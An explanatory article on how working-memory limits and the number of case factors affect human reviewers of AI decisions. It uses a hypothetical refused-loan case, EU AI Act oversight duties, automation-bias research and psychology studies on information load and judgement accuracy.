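# Cognitive load and the number of factors in human review of AI decisions

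## What a reviewer of an AI decision has to do, and the limits of working memory

In human review of AI decisions, a person called the reviewer checks what an AI system has decided and can approve, change or reject it. Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use this review as a safeguard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries whose laws already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions. A factor is any piece of information about the case that bears on the decision. Researchers in different fields also call factors cues, variables, attributes or features.

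A model can combine hundreds of factors in a single calculation, while a person can weigh only a few together. How much this difference matters depends on what the reviewer has to do and how the factors relate to one another. In much of the research, people made their own judgements rather than checking a machine's, so the findings often apply only indirectly to review.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed roofer applies to a bank for a loan in February. The bank's model uses 40 factors, including his income, debts, missed payments and years at his address, to calculate a score of 570. The bank lends only at 600 or above, so the model's output is a refusal. A loan officer must now uphold or overturn it.

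That instruction could mean any of three jobs. The officer might judge the applicant afresh, setting the score aside and deciding for herself whether he will repay. She needs to know about lending and borrowers to do this, and she could do it without the model.

The reviewer might instead have to predict the model's output for this applicant, or for the same man if he had half the debt. To do this, she needs to know the model. A correct prediction shows that she understands how the model behaves, but not whether it behaves well.

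Or she might have to spot that the model is wrong. A clerk may have typed a monthly income into the box for annual income. The model may deduct points for something that is harmless in the roofing trade, or its 40 factors may not include a signed contract for the spring, which should decide the case.

Skill at one of these jobs does not guarantee skill at another. An officer who knows how the model usually decides may predict every refusal but overturn none of the wrong ones. An experienced lender may judge applicants well on her own but add nothing as a checker, if she disagrees with the model mainly when it is right. So a bank cannot tell whether its officers will catch mistakes just from an experiment that measures how well people judge cases or predict a model's decisions.

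### Working memory, chunks and cognitive load

Whichever job she has, the officer relies on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. When she compares the roofer's income this winter with his income last summer while keeping his monthly repayments in mind, all of those figures occupy it.

The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that working memory holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan later put the figure at about four when people cannot group the items or silently repeat them. Grouping makes such a difference because one item can be a "chunk", several pieces of information that a person has learned to handle as one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press summary of research described below, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg together as a single step, while a novice has to think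 about each ingredient. Similarly, a lender with years of practice may take in "seasonal trade, quiet winter" as one thing.

The numbers seven and four concern how much a person can keep in mind. Neither is the number of factors a reviewer can use, because the officer has the file in front of her and can look at it again whenever she likes. The hard part is what she has to do with the information once she has looked.

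Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation make on working memory. John Sweller, an educational psychologist, distinguished the load that comes from the task itself from the load that comes from how it is presented. The roofer's file contains both. Whether his recent fall in income is a bad sign depends on his trade and the time of year, so the officer has to consider these together however the screen is laid out. But if the income figures are on the first page and his occupation is on the third, she also has to remember one while she looks for the other, and the bank could prevent this by putting them on the same page. Load from the task is harder to remove. The bank can give the officer a different task, or she can learn to handle more of the material as chunks.

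### How many variables people can relate at once

Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, argued that people become overloaded when they must relate too many things to one another within one decision. In a 1998 university news release, he described operators who have all the knowledge and skill a task requires but still get into difficulty because they have to integrate too much information at once. He put the general limit at relations between four variables in parallel.

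Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested where that limit lies. Such tests are difficult because people break large problems into smaller ones and solve those, so the experimenter ends up measuring the size of the pieces. The researchers therefore used statistical interactions, which resist being broken up. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For instance, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference may be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. This is a two-way interaction. If that difference between carrot and chocolate cakes changes when the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way, and a correct description must include all three variables.

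*What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory"?* (Raemon, 2019) reproduces the study's method section, which describes the participants as 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this kind of data. Each problem paired a bar graph of made-up data on an everyday topic with an incomplete verbal description, and participants had to choose the wording that matched the graph. The interactions ranged from two-way to five-way. The researchers timed the answers and asked participants after each problem how confident they were.

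More complicated problems usually come with longer sentences and more bars, and either could have slowed people down, so the researchers kept the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could in the key comparisons. They compared a pair of two-way interactions with one three-way interaction, with eight bars on each side, and a pair of three-way interactions with one four-way interaction. All variables had only two values. The problems in each comparison differed in how many variables the participant had to consider together.

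Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. According to the press summary, one participant said, "I kept losing information," and another said that everything fell apart and they had to go back. Confidence fell as the problems grew harder, unlike in studies that only give people more factors about a case, where people become more confident than their accuracy justifies. As Raemon points out in a post, the graph stayed in view throughout, so forgetting what was on the page cannot explain the failures.

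The press summary reports that people can process at most four variables at a time, but the experiment does not show that an officer with 40 factors is helpless. The researchers chose material in which every variable had to be considered together with all the others, to stop people from taking them one by one. In many real decisions, people can take the factors one by one. An officer can note that the roofer's debts are low, then that he has no missed payments, and go on down the list. The study contains no evidence on how many factors a person can work through in this way, or how well.

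The study's participants described a whole pattern; they did not check a machine or decide a case. Loan officers might do worse than these participants, because few of them read graphs of interactions as readily as academic psychologists do. They might also do better, because they know their own material, whereas the experimenters deliberately made up data that nobody could know. It would be a mistake to write "four factors" into a procedure based on a study of 30 people interpreting made-up data about cakes. Still, the sharp fall in performance between three and five variables that must be considered jointly is the best reason in this literature to ask how many such factors any review task has.

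Halford also said, in a University of Queensland release (2005), that people pushed beyond the limit at work may stop or, more seriously, may fall back on a simplified version of the task that leaves some aspects out, and so decide wrongly. He thought this most likely under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances. The experiment did not test that prediction. If it holds for reviewers, an overloaded officer may sign after glancing at the score and two or three familiar factors, without reporting that she cannot cope.

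### When factors depend on one another

The simplest kind of scoring model adds up points. If x₁ to x₄₀ are the applicant's 40 factors, w₁ to w₄₀ the points that the model attaches to each, and b a fixed starting value, then

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

An officer who has the weights could check this sum by hand. At each line she needs only one factor, one weight and the running total, so she never reaches Halford's limit, even with 40 factors. The work is tedious, and she may make mistakes.

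Now suppose that x₁ is 1 if the applicant's income has fallen over the past three months and 0 otherwise, and that the model deducts 40 points for a fall. The deduction may be reasonable for a salaried clerk, whose income could have fallen because of a lost job, but a roofer applying in February has the same fall in income every winter. If x₂ is 1 for people in seasonal trades, a better model would add the term w₁₂x₁x₂, with w₁₂ = +40, which cancels the deduction only when both factors are present. The roofer's score would rise from 570 to 610, and he would get his loan. Factors like these, whose meanings depend on one another, are interacting factors, and the officer must consider them together.

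The month matters too, because a roofer whose income falls in July is a worse risk than one whose income falls in February. But a July fall may be harmless if the roofer was in hospital and his insurer paid his bills. The officer cannot interpret any of these four factors without the other three. A fifth would bring her to the number at which Halford's participants were guessing.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of factors.

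| Yes/no factors | Possible combinations of answers | Pairs of factors | Sets of three factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 780 | 9,880 |

With n yes/no factors, there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, so five factors give 32. The number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, so 40 factors give 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If an officer spent ten seconds on each pair in the roofer's file, checking whether one factor changes the meaning of the other, the pairs alone would take two hours and ten minutes, not counting sets of three.

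These numbers overstate the problem in one respect, because a single applicant has only one combination of answers. The officer never needs to survey all 32, let alone a trillion, and most of the 780 pairs will have no interaction worth examining. But the numbers also understate the problem, because she does not know beforehand which pairs matter, and to decide whether the model is right about this combination, she has to compare it with similar ones, such as the same man in July or a clerk with the same fall in income. The participants made a similar comparison with the bars.

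Two files of 40 factors can therefore make very different demands on the officer. She needs patience and a well-arranged page if the factors simply add up, but she may fail on just five or six of them if the effect of each depends on the others.

### What EU law requires of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, has an article on this kind of work. The article applies to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the article would normally cover a lending model like the one in the example. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. The bank in the example is the deployer.

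Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the article as it stood on 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

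- understand its capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

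The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This list mostly describes the third of the loan officer's three jobs. She must be able to notice that something is wrong and reverse the result. Interpreting the output requires some of the knowledge she would use to predict the model. The list does not require her to make her own judgment of the roofer, though she may find it hard to detect a bad refusal if she doesn't. The article also does not set a maximum number of factors, a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that the overseer must catch. It specifies a number of people only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

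These duties do not yet apply. For Annex III systems, they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the date as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, the date is 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and the late creation of national bodies and procedures for assessing compliance. Under the amended rules, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private bank that puts its lending model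 into service in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could go on using it without meeting Article 14.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define the word. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what must be true of a person who can be counted on to reduce it. There must be an action that would avert the harm, and the person must know about the danger and the action, be capable of carrying it out, and want to do so. They derive four conditions from this, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for effective oversight.

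Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The loan officer lacks it if a manager routinely reinstates every refusal she overturns. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what the result would be. Self-control means that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which a person worn out by a long shift may be unable to do. Fitting intentions means that she intends to do the job properly. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of files she closes may meet the other three conditions and still let bad refusals pass.

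The limits of working memory bear most directly on epistemic access. On this definition, access depends on what the officer knows, so a bank that puts all 40 factors on her screen has not necessarily given her access. She may see "roofer" and "February" on the page without realizing that the winter fall in income is harmless. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose, and leave open how much that is in any particular setting. They also point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding the system's output but not its input, which can be just as important. That omission matters here because the input is the officer's 40 factors.

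The paper is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the links between working conditions and the four requirements need empirical study. The conditions can help find the weak point in a review procedure, but they are not evidence that ordinary people, given decent conditions, will catch a model's mistakes. Critics doubt that they will. Ben Green, whose work the paper discusses, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do so. Sterz and colleagues reply that the record is mixed and includes documented cases of people identifying a system's errors.

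### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence, is easily confused with overreliance, which is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Researchers have to infer the bias from behaviour, but they can count cases of overreliance if they know which outputs were wrong. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and override a correct output. A bank that looked only at overreliance could eliminate it by having its officers reject every output, including the correct ones.

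A high rate of agreement with an AI system does not show whether reviewers are judging its output or deferring to it. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a model called HART to rate how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers still made the decisions, but they frequently followed the model's rating, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions. The Supervisor treats this as a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but following a rating is a mistake only when the rating is wrong, and the paper gives no figures on how often it was.

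The EDPS also describes a study of mammograms, which is more informative because the researchers knew which suggestions were incorrect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system, and their accuracy declined significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists had the system's output in front of them, so their task was closer to the loan officer's than interpreting Halford's graphs was.

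Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with a system that performs well, because people can then rationally turn their attention to other tasks. An officer who has found nothing wrong in 200 refusals has some reason to spend less time on the next one. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

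Overreliance can also occur without automation bias. The officer may distrust the model, read the roofer's whole file, and still uphold a wrong refusal because she could not consider the income, trade, month and insurance together. A warning about automation bias would not help her. She needs a task with fewer factors to weigh at once, or a display that puts the four side by side. An officer who never opened the file needs a different remedy, because the display cannot help her until she opens it.

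The AI Act names the first of these failures, automation bias, but covers the second only through its general wording about understanding and interpretation. Even for automation bias, the Act requires the provider only to enable awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. For example, the bank, as deployer, decides how many files the officer must clear in an afternoon, and the model's provider may never know that number.

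## How accuracy, consistency and confidence change as factors are added

A loan officer may be able to stay within Halford's limit by taking the roofer's 40 factors one at a time, but she still has to combine them all into one decision. Psychologists have studied such decisions by varying how many factors they give people. They usually measure accuracy, which is how often people are right, and confidence, which is how often people expect to be right. Some also measure consistency, which is how closely people's judgements match their earlier ones when they see the same facts again.

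In all the experiments in this section, people made their own predictions, ratings or diagnoses rather than checking an AI system's output. The results apply most directly to an officer who sets the model's score aside and judges the applicant from scratch.

### Confidence rises faster than accuracy

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether clinicians are right to grow more confident as they read more of a case. He gave 32 psychologists with varying levels of experience a file on the life of one relatively normal person, divided into four chronological parts. After each part, they answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, reports that their confidence rose strongly but their accuracy barely improved.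 Because all 32 read the same file, part of the result may be specific to that case.

Paul Slovic of the Oregon Research Institute used more cases and let the judges choose their own factors. His 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, drew on a study of eight expert handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. Each handicapper looked at a list of 88 variables from racing records, such as the weight the horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse last ran. He picked the five he would want if he could have only five, then did the same for 10, 20 and 40.

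Slovic then gave the handicapper data on 40 past races, with nothing that could identify the horses, and asked him to rank the top five horses in each. He did this four times for every race, starting with his five chosen variables and ending with 40, and each time stated his confidence as a percentage.

*Additional information*, a set of teaching notes by Collins, reports that the handicappers picked 17% of the winners whether they had five, ten or 40 variables. They expected to pick 19% with five variables, 24% with ten and over 30% with 40. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have picked about 10% of the winners. With 40 variables, the handicappers expected at least 12 winners over 40 races and picked about seven.

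Although average accuracy stayed flat, three of the eight men became less accurate as they received more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. Each man judged only 40 races, so picking one more winner raised his score by 2.5 percentage points, and some of these differences may be due to chance. The rise in confidence is less likely to be due to chance, because it occurred in all eight.

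Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time from the same information. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces an extract from the talk that lists three measures of how much they changed their minds: how often they named a different winner, how often any of the five ranks changed, and how far the horses moved in the rankings. On all three, the handicappers were less consistent when they had more variables. A loan officer with the same problem might refuse the roofer on Monday and approve him on Thursday from an identical file, so one of the two decisions must be wrong.

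Two features of Slovic's design limit what a bank can conclude from the study. The handicappers put the variables they thought most useful first, so the study gives no reason to think that any five factors would do as well as 40. Each man also always saw the small set first and then returned to the same race, so some of his extra confidence may have come from going over it again. The same may be true of Oskamp's psychologists, who also returned to a single case.

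Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, also found in three further studies that confidence increased more than accuracy as people received more information. In one study, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), college football experts predicted the results of games without knowing which schools were playing. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for the limits on their ability to use additional information. An officer may reason that a decision based on 40 facts must be better than one based on five, and she would be right if she could make good use of all 40.

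A more recent experiment gave a weaker result. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, asked 86 American undergraduates to diagnose imaginary patients with one of four illnesses. The students learned each patient's symptoms in three stages and gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating after each stage. Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, averaged 15 percentage points at the first stage, 19 at the second and 21 at the third, but this rise was not statistically significant. Accuracy did not change significantly either. Three stages of symptoms is a much smaller range than five to 40 variables, so the experiment was not a strong test of what happens with a long file.

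The students' preparation made a clearer difference. One group received no medical information. Another studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes and then returned it, while a third kept the sheet throughout. By the last stage, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 23 points in the group with no sheet, 37 in the five-minute group and 3 in the group that kept it. The five-minute group was also about nine points less accurate than each of the others, but this difference disappeared in a second experiment with the same students.

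In that second experiment, the students could decide whether to see more symptoms. After the first stage, the five-minute group, which was the most overconfident, asked for more in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. Hong and colleagues attribute this to brief knowledge, but the group that kept the sheet could also look things up instead of relying on memory. If the result carries over to lending, a bank might do better to keep its guidance on the officer's screen than to cover it once in a morning's training.

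### Added factors that lower accuracy

One extra fact can make people's predictions less accurate. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw statistics such as win records and the halftime score, and half also saw the teams' names. Basketball fans were more confident when they knew the names and believed that the names improved their predictions. But knowing the names made people less accurate because they paid less attention to the statistics. One reason was that they tended to bet on more familiar teams even when the statistics favoured the opponent. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less.

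A shortage of working memory probably doesn't explain this, because there were only a win record, a halftime score and a pair of names to consider. The names did harm by drawing attention away from better evidence. A well-known employer or a respectable address could do the same on a loan file. If so, the bank could cut the file from 40 factors to five and still have the problem if the distracting factor was one of the five.

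Betty Goldsberry's *In Search of the Components of Task Induced Judgment Decrements* (Rice University, 1983) reports an experiment in which every added factor was relevant. Twenty-four psychology students rated made-up applicants for a secretarial job, using scores for three, four or five skills, such as typing and telephone use. The correct rating was a weighted sum of the scores, and the skills were unrelated to one another, so each one added new information. Goldsberry told half of the students the exact weights and the other half only the order of importance, whereas experiments of this kind often make people learn the weights from feedback.

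Each student rated 80 applicants in each of three sessions, about a week apart, and did all the arithmetic in their head. A rating counted as a hit if it fell within 0.2 cm of the correct point on the scale. Goldsberry measured consistency by comparing a student's early and late ratings of the same applicants.

| Skills shown | Hits | Correlation with the correct rating | Correlation between early and late ratings |
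|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 39% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Students who knew the exact weights did no better than those who knew only their order. When students had more skills to combine, the weights they used were further from the correct ones, and they applied those weights less consistently.

The skills in this task did not interact, but accuracy still dropped when Goldsberry increased their number from three to four. Her students had nowhere to write down a running total, so much of the difficulty may disappear if the bank's screen calculates the total.

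It would be wrong to conclude directly from the table that people should see only three skills. Goldsberry compared each rating with the correct answer for the skills on the page, so a student who saw three lost nothing for missing the other two. But her figures allow a rough estimate of what the omission would cost. In the five-skill version, the weights were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose a student sees only the skills weighted 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. If the skills are unrelated and equally variable, perfect use of those three would give a correlation with the full five-skill rating of

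√[(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²) / (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²)] = √(0.17 / 0.22) ≈ 0.88

When students used three skills, their ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with the correct three-skill answer, so the estimate falls to 0.91 × 0.88, or about 0.80. Students who saw all five skills reached 0.74. On this estimate, leaving out two skills that carry 30% of the weight would lower accuracy slightly less than the mistakes people make when they try to use all five.

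Goldsberry did not run this comparison, and the difference is small for an experiment with 24 students. The estimate also assumes that the designer knows which skills matter most and that their importance is the same in every case. For example, a signed contract for the spring might decide the roofer's application but be irrelevant to most others.

### Evidence that more information helps

Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, found the opposite of Slovic's result. They asked some people for a single best estimate of a quantity, and others for a low and a high figure, chosen so that the true value had a 5% chance of being below the low one and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If people judge their uncertainty correctly, 90% of the true values should fall between the two figures. Participants set the figures too close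 together, as people usually do, which is a form of overconfidence. But when they had more information, their predictions became more accurate and they set the figures further apart, so their overconfidence fell.

This conflicts with the handicapping study, but the two studies measured confidence differently. A handicapper gave the chance that his ranking was right. Peterson and Pitz's participants estimated how far off they might be, and they may have seen from the extra information how many things could push the answer up or down. Instead of asking its officers how sure they are, a bank could try asking them for a range, such as the lowest and highest likely chance that the roofer will default. Peterson and Pitz did not test loan officers, so the bank would have to test whether this helps.

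Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, expected extra information to mislead people and were surprised when it helped. Participants studied a few examples before a test. Some saw the examples with the right answers, while others saw the same examples without them. In the first experiment, 52 people studied ten handwriting samples for five minutes, then judged whether new samples came from Americans or Europeans. Other experiments asked whether an ulcer was malignant, whether a share price had risen and how a horse had done in a race. Each question had two possible answers.

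| Task | Correct after examples with answers | Correct after examples without answers | Mean confidence with answers | Mean confidence without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77.0% | 53.3% | 74.5% | 64.5% |
| Ulcers | 76.3% | 58.5% | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Share prices | 49.3% | 44.0% | 64.3% | 67.1% |
| Horse races | 41.5% | 39.1% | 60.3% | 65.1% |

The answers made people much more accurate on handwriting and ulcers, and their extra confidence was justified. On shares and horses, people did no better than chance with or without the answers, but they still expected to be right at least 60% of the time. Both groups saw the same number of factors in each case. The answers added information about how those factors relate to the outcome, which helped only where a few examples could reveal a useful relationship.

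Reviews of information overload often describe an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with the first few factors, levels off, and then falls once there are more than the judge can handle. The curve is plausible, but none of these experiments shows all of it. Slovic's handicappers began with five variables, so the experiment could not show any improvement below five, and their average accuracy did not fall even at 40. Goldsberry's students did worse as the number of skills rose from three to five, but the standard they were measured against changed with the number of skills. A bank cannot use such a curve to set a maximum number of factors, because the peak could be at a different number for each task.

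*Role of actively openminded thinking in information acquisition accuracy and calibration* argues that people more often stop too early than read too much, claiming that they "rarely 'overthink' before making an estimate or forecast". The five-minute group in the diagnosis experiment fits that claim, since they could have seen more symptoms but often chose not to. But the same paper accepts that people who gather more information do not always make better forecasts. An officer could also make both mistakes on one file, by reading 40 routine entries and never asking why the roofer's income fell.

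### Validity, overlap, time and feedback

Whether an extra factor improves or spoils a judgement depends partly on its validity, meaning how well it predicts the outcome. But a factor that predicts fairly well can still do harm if it displaces a better one. *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions* (Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds, 2011) found that Turkish students who knew very little about English football predicted its matches about as well as English students did. The Turkish students chose teams that they had heard of, or whose cities they had heard of. Familiarity served them well enough because they had little else to go on. The basketball fans had a halftime score, and familiarity led them to rely on it less.

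The CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence distinguishes four kinds of new information, which fit the roofer's file quite well:

- More detail on a factor the officer already considers, such as a daily record of a bank balance she has seen by the month, will seldom change the decision.
- A new factor with little bearing on repayment will not help either.
- A correction to an important value can change everything, for instance if a clerk has entered the roofer's monthly income as his annual income.
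- An explanation of how the factors work, such as the fact that roofers earn less every winter, can change how she reads the whole file.

According to the chapter, most of what analysts receive is detail and minor factors. These raise confidence because so much material seems to support the conclusion, but they do little to improve accuracy. The chapter notes that contradictory information is an exception and can make an analyst less confident. That drop in confidence may be what a loan officer needs when the model is wrong.

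Overlap between factors makes a file look stronger than it is. Suppose five factors each have a correlation of 0.3 with repayment, and the officer takes their average. If r is that correlation, k the number of factors and c the correlation between any two of them, then the average has a correlation with repayment of

r × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)c)]

The result is 0.67 when the five factors are unrelated (c = 0), but only 0.33, hardly better than a single factor, when they largely repeat one another (c = 0.8). For example, last month's income, income over three months and the current bank balance may all be low because the roofer has had no work since November. An officer who treats them as three separate warnings would then be counting the same lack of work three times.

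Time affects how many factors a person can use. In her second experiment, Goldsberry gave 48 students four skills and allowed them 15, 10 or 5 seconds per applicant. When all four skills counted equally, hits fell from 74% at 15 seconds to 71% at 10 and 54% at 5. The correlation between early and late ratings fell from 0.94 to 0.72. When all the weights differed, students scored only 44% even at 15 seconds, and the shorter limits made less difference. At 15 seconds for four skills, an officer would need two and a half minutes for 40 factors, assuming each took the same time. If the bank adds factors without lowering her daily quota, she has less time for each one.

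People need feedback to learn which factors predict the outcome. The CIA chapter points out that intelligence analysts get little systematic feedback, and that even when they predict an event correctly, they often cannot tell whether their reasons were right. A loan officer who upholds refusals gets even less feedback, because the bank never lends to the people she turns down and so never learns which of them would have repaid. She could review refusals for years without learning which factors had misled her. But quick results don't guarantee good judgement. Handicappers can learn the result of a race within minutes, and Slovic's experts still expected too much from their extra variables.

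### Signs that a manager could observe

A manager cannot tell from an officer's manner whether the officer has too much to consider. Ruscio (2000) points out that people often take inflated confidence as a sign of accuracy, both in themselves and in others. He cites research in which witnesses who sounded confident had more influence in court, whether or not their testimony was valid. Visible thoroughness can also mislead. According to the CIA chapter, medical students who said they aimed to collect information thoroughly diagnosed significantly less accurately than average. The students had chosen their own approach, so thoroughness may not have caused the errors, but it clearly did not guarantee an accurate diagnosis.

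A more useful sign is whether the officer changes her decision when she sees the same file again. The manager can remove the name and address from a few old files and return them to her some weeks later, when she is unlikely to recognise them. If she reverses herself more often on 40-factor files than on shorter versions of similar cases, the extra factors are probably making her less consistent. The manager needs the shorter files for comparison because tiredness or vague lending rules could also make the officer inconsistent. An officer who refuses everybody would never reverse herself, so the manager also has to check accuracy.

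To measure accuracy, the manager needs cases with known outcomes, such as old approved loans that customers later repaid or failed to repay. The officer judges each case without seeing the outcome and says how likely she is to be right. Suppose she gets 34 out of 50 right (68%) with both ten-factor and 40-factor files, but her average confidence is 75% with the short files and 85% with the long ones. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy has grown from 7 points to 17, because the extra 30 factors made her more confident but no more accurate. Approved loans don't represent the applications the bank refuses, so this test can show the pattern but not how many wrong refusals she lets through.

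The manager can find weaker clues in ordinary records. If long files take the officer no more time than short ones, she may be skipping most of the entries, as Halford predicted overloaded people would. She may also stop asking for missing documents once the file looks full, much as the most overconfident students asked for fewer symptoms. Her written reasons may list a dozen factors while her decisions follow two or three. None of these clues is conclusive. An experienced officer, for example, may read quickly because she recognises the pattern. The manager can check by removing the factors the officer seems not to use and seeing whether her decisions on known cases get worse.

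## Choosing which factors the reviewer sees

Suppose the bank wants to shorten the roofer's file. Each of the 40 factors gives the loan officer some evidence about whether he will repay, but it may also make her weigh the others less well. Psychologists have an equation that puts this gain and loss on the same scale. They have used it mainly to study people who make their own predictions. The only experiments in which people also saw an AI prediction were some of those on private information.

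### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking at something through a lens. The officer cannot see whether the roofer will repay. She sees only factors that have an imperfect relation to repayment, and has to infer the answer from them. In 1964 researchers turned this lens model into an equation:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Accuracy here means the correlation, over many cases, between a person's judgements and what actually happened. The other terms are correlations too, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define them:

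- Re is the predictability of the outcome: the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of the factors that predicts it best.
- Rs is the consistency of the person: the correlation between her judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is matching: the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is 1 if she gives the factors the same relative weights as the best sum does.
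- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she tends to depart from her usual weights in the same cases, and in the same direction, as the outcome departs from the best sum.

In an invented example, the bank shows its officers ten factors, and the best weighted sum of those ten has a correlation of 0.70 with repayment. The officers apply their own weights steadily, with an Rs of 0.90. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their weights match the best ones exactly (G = 1) and let C be 0, so that the second half of the equation disappears. Their accuracy is

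1 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

The bank then adds 15 more factors. These are informative, so Re rises to 0.75, but the officers now apply their weights less steadily and Rs falls to 0.75:

1 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56

The officers have better evidence but make worse predictions, because Re has risen by 7% while Rs has fallen by 17%. To break even, they would have needed an Rs of 0.63 / 0.75 = 0.84. More generally, when C is 0, an extra factor is worth showing only if it raises Re by a larger proportion than it lowers G × Rs.

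Rs measures how closely a simple weighted sum reproduces an officer's judgements, which differs slightly from whether she would give the same judgement twice. An officer who always forgives a winter fall in income for roofers, and never for clerks, could repeat her judgements perfectly. Her Rs would still be lower, because no simple weighted sum would reproduce those judgements exactly. If she is right to forgive the roofers, the benefit appears in C.

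In practice, extra factors may reduce accuracy by lowering G rather than Rs. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found an average accuracy of 0.55. G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three factors and 0.71 in tasks with more, while Rs did not vary with the number of factors. If Rs stays at 0.80 in the example and G falls from 0.88 to 0.71, accuracy drops from 0.88 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.49 to 0.71 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.43, about the same loss as before.

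Other evidence on consistency is conflicting. The Brunswik Society (2025) lists the number of factors as one influence on consistency, and Goldsberry's students became less consistent when she gave them more than three skills to combine. But *Effect of Cue Cardinality, Cue Representation and Judgment Options on Human Judgments* reports laboratory experiments in which the number of factors had no detectable effect on judgement. The pooled figures can't show whether a long loan file would make officers less consistent, because Karelaia and Hogarth put every task with more than three factors in one group, and those tasks may have been harder for other reasons. A bank would have to measure the effect on its own officers.

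### Why a few factors can be enough

Many factors on a file repeat one another. Suppose the roofer's income over the past year has a correlation of 0.5 with repayment, and his current bank balance a correlation of 0.4. If r₁ and r₂ are those two figures and c is the correlation between the factors themselves, the best weighted sum of the two has a correlation with repayment of

√[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂c) / (1 − c²)]

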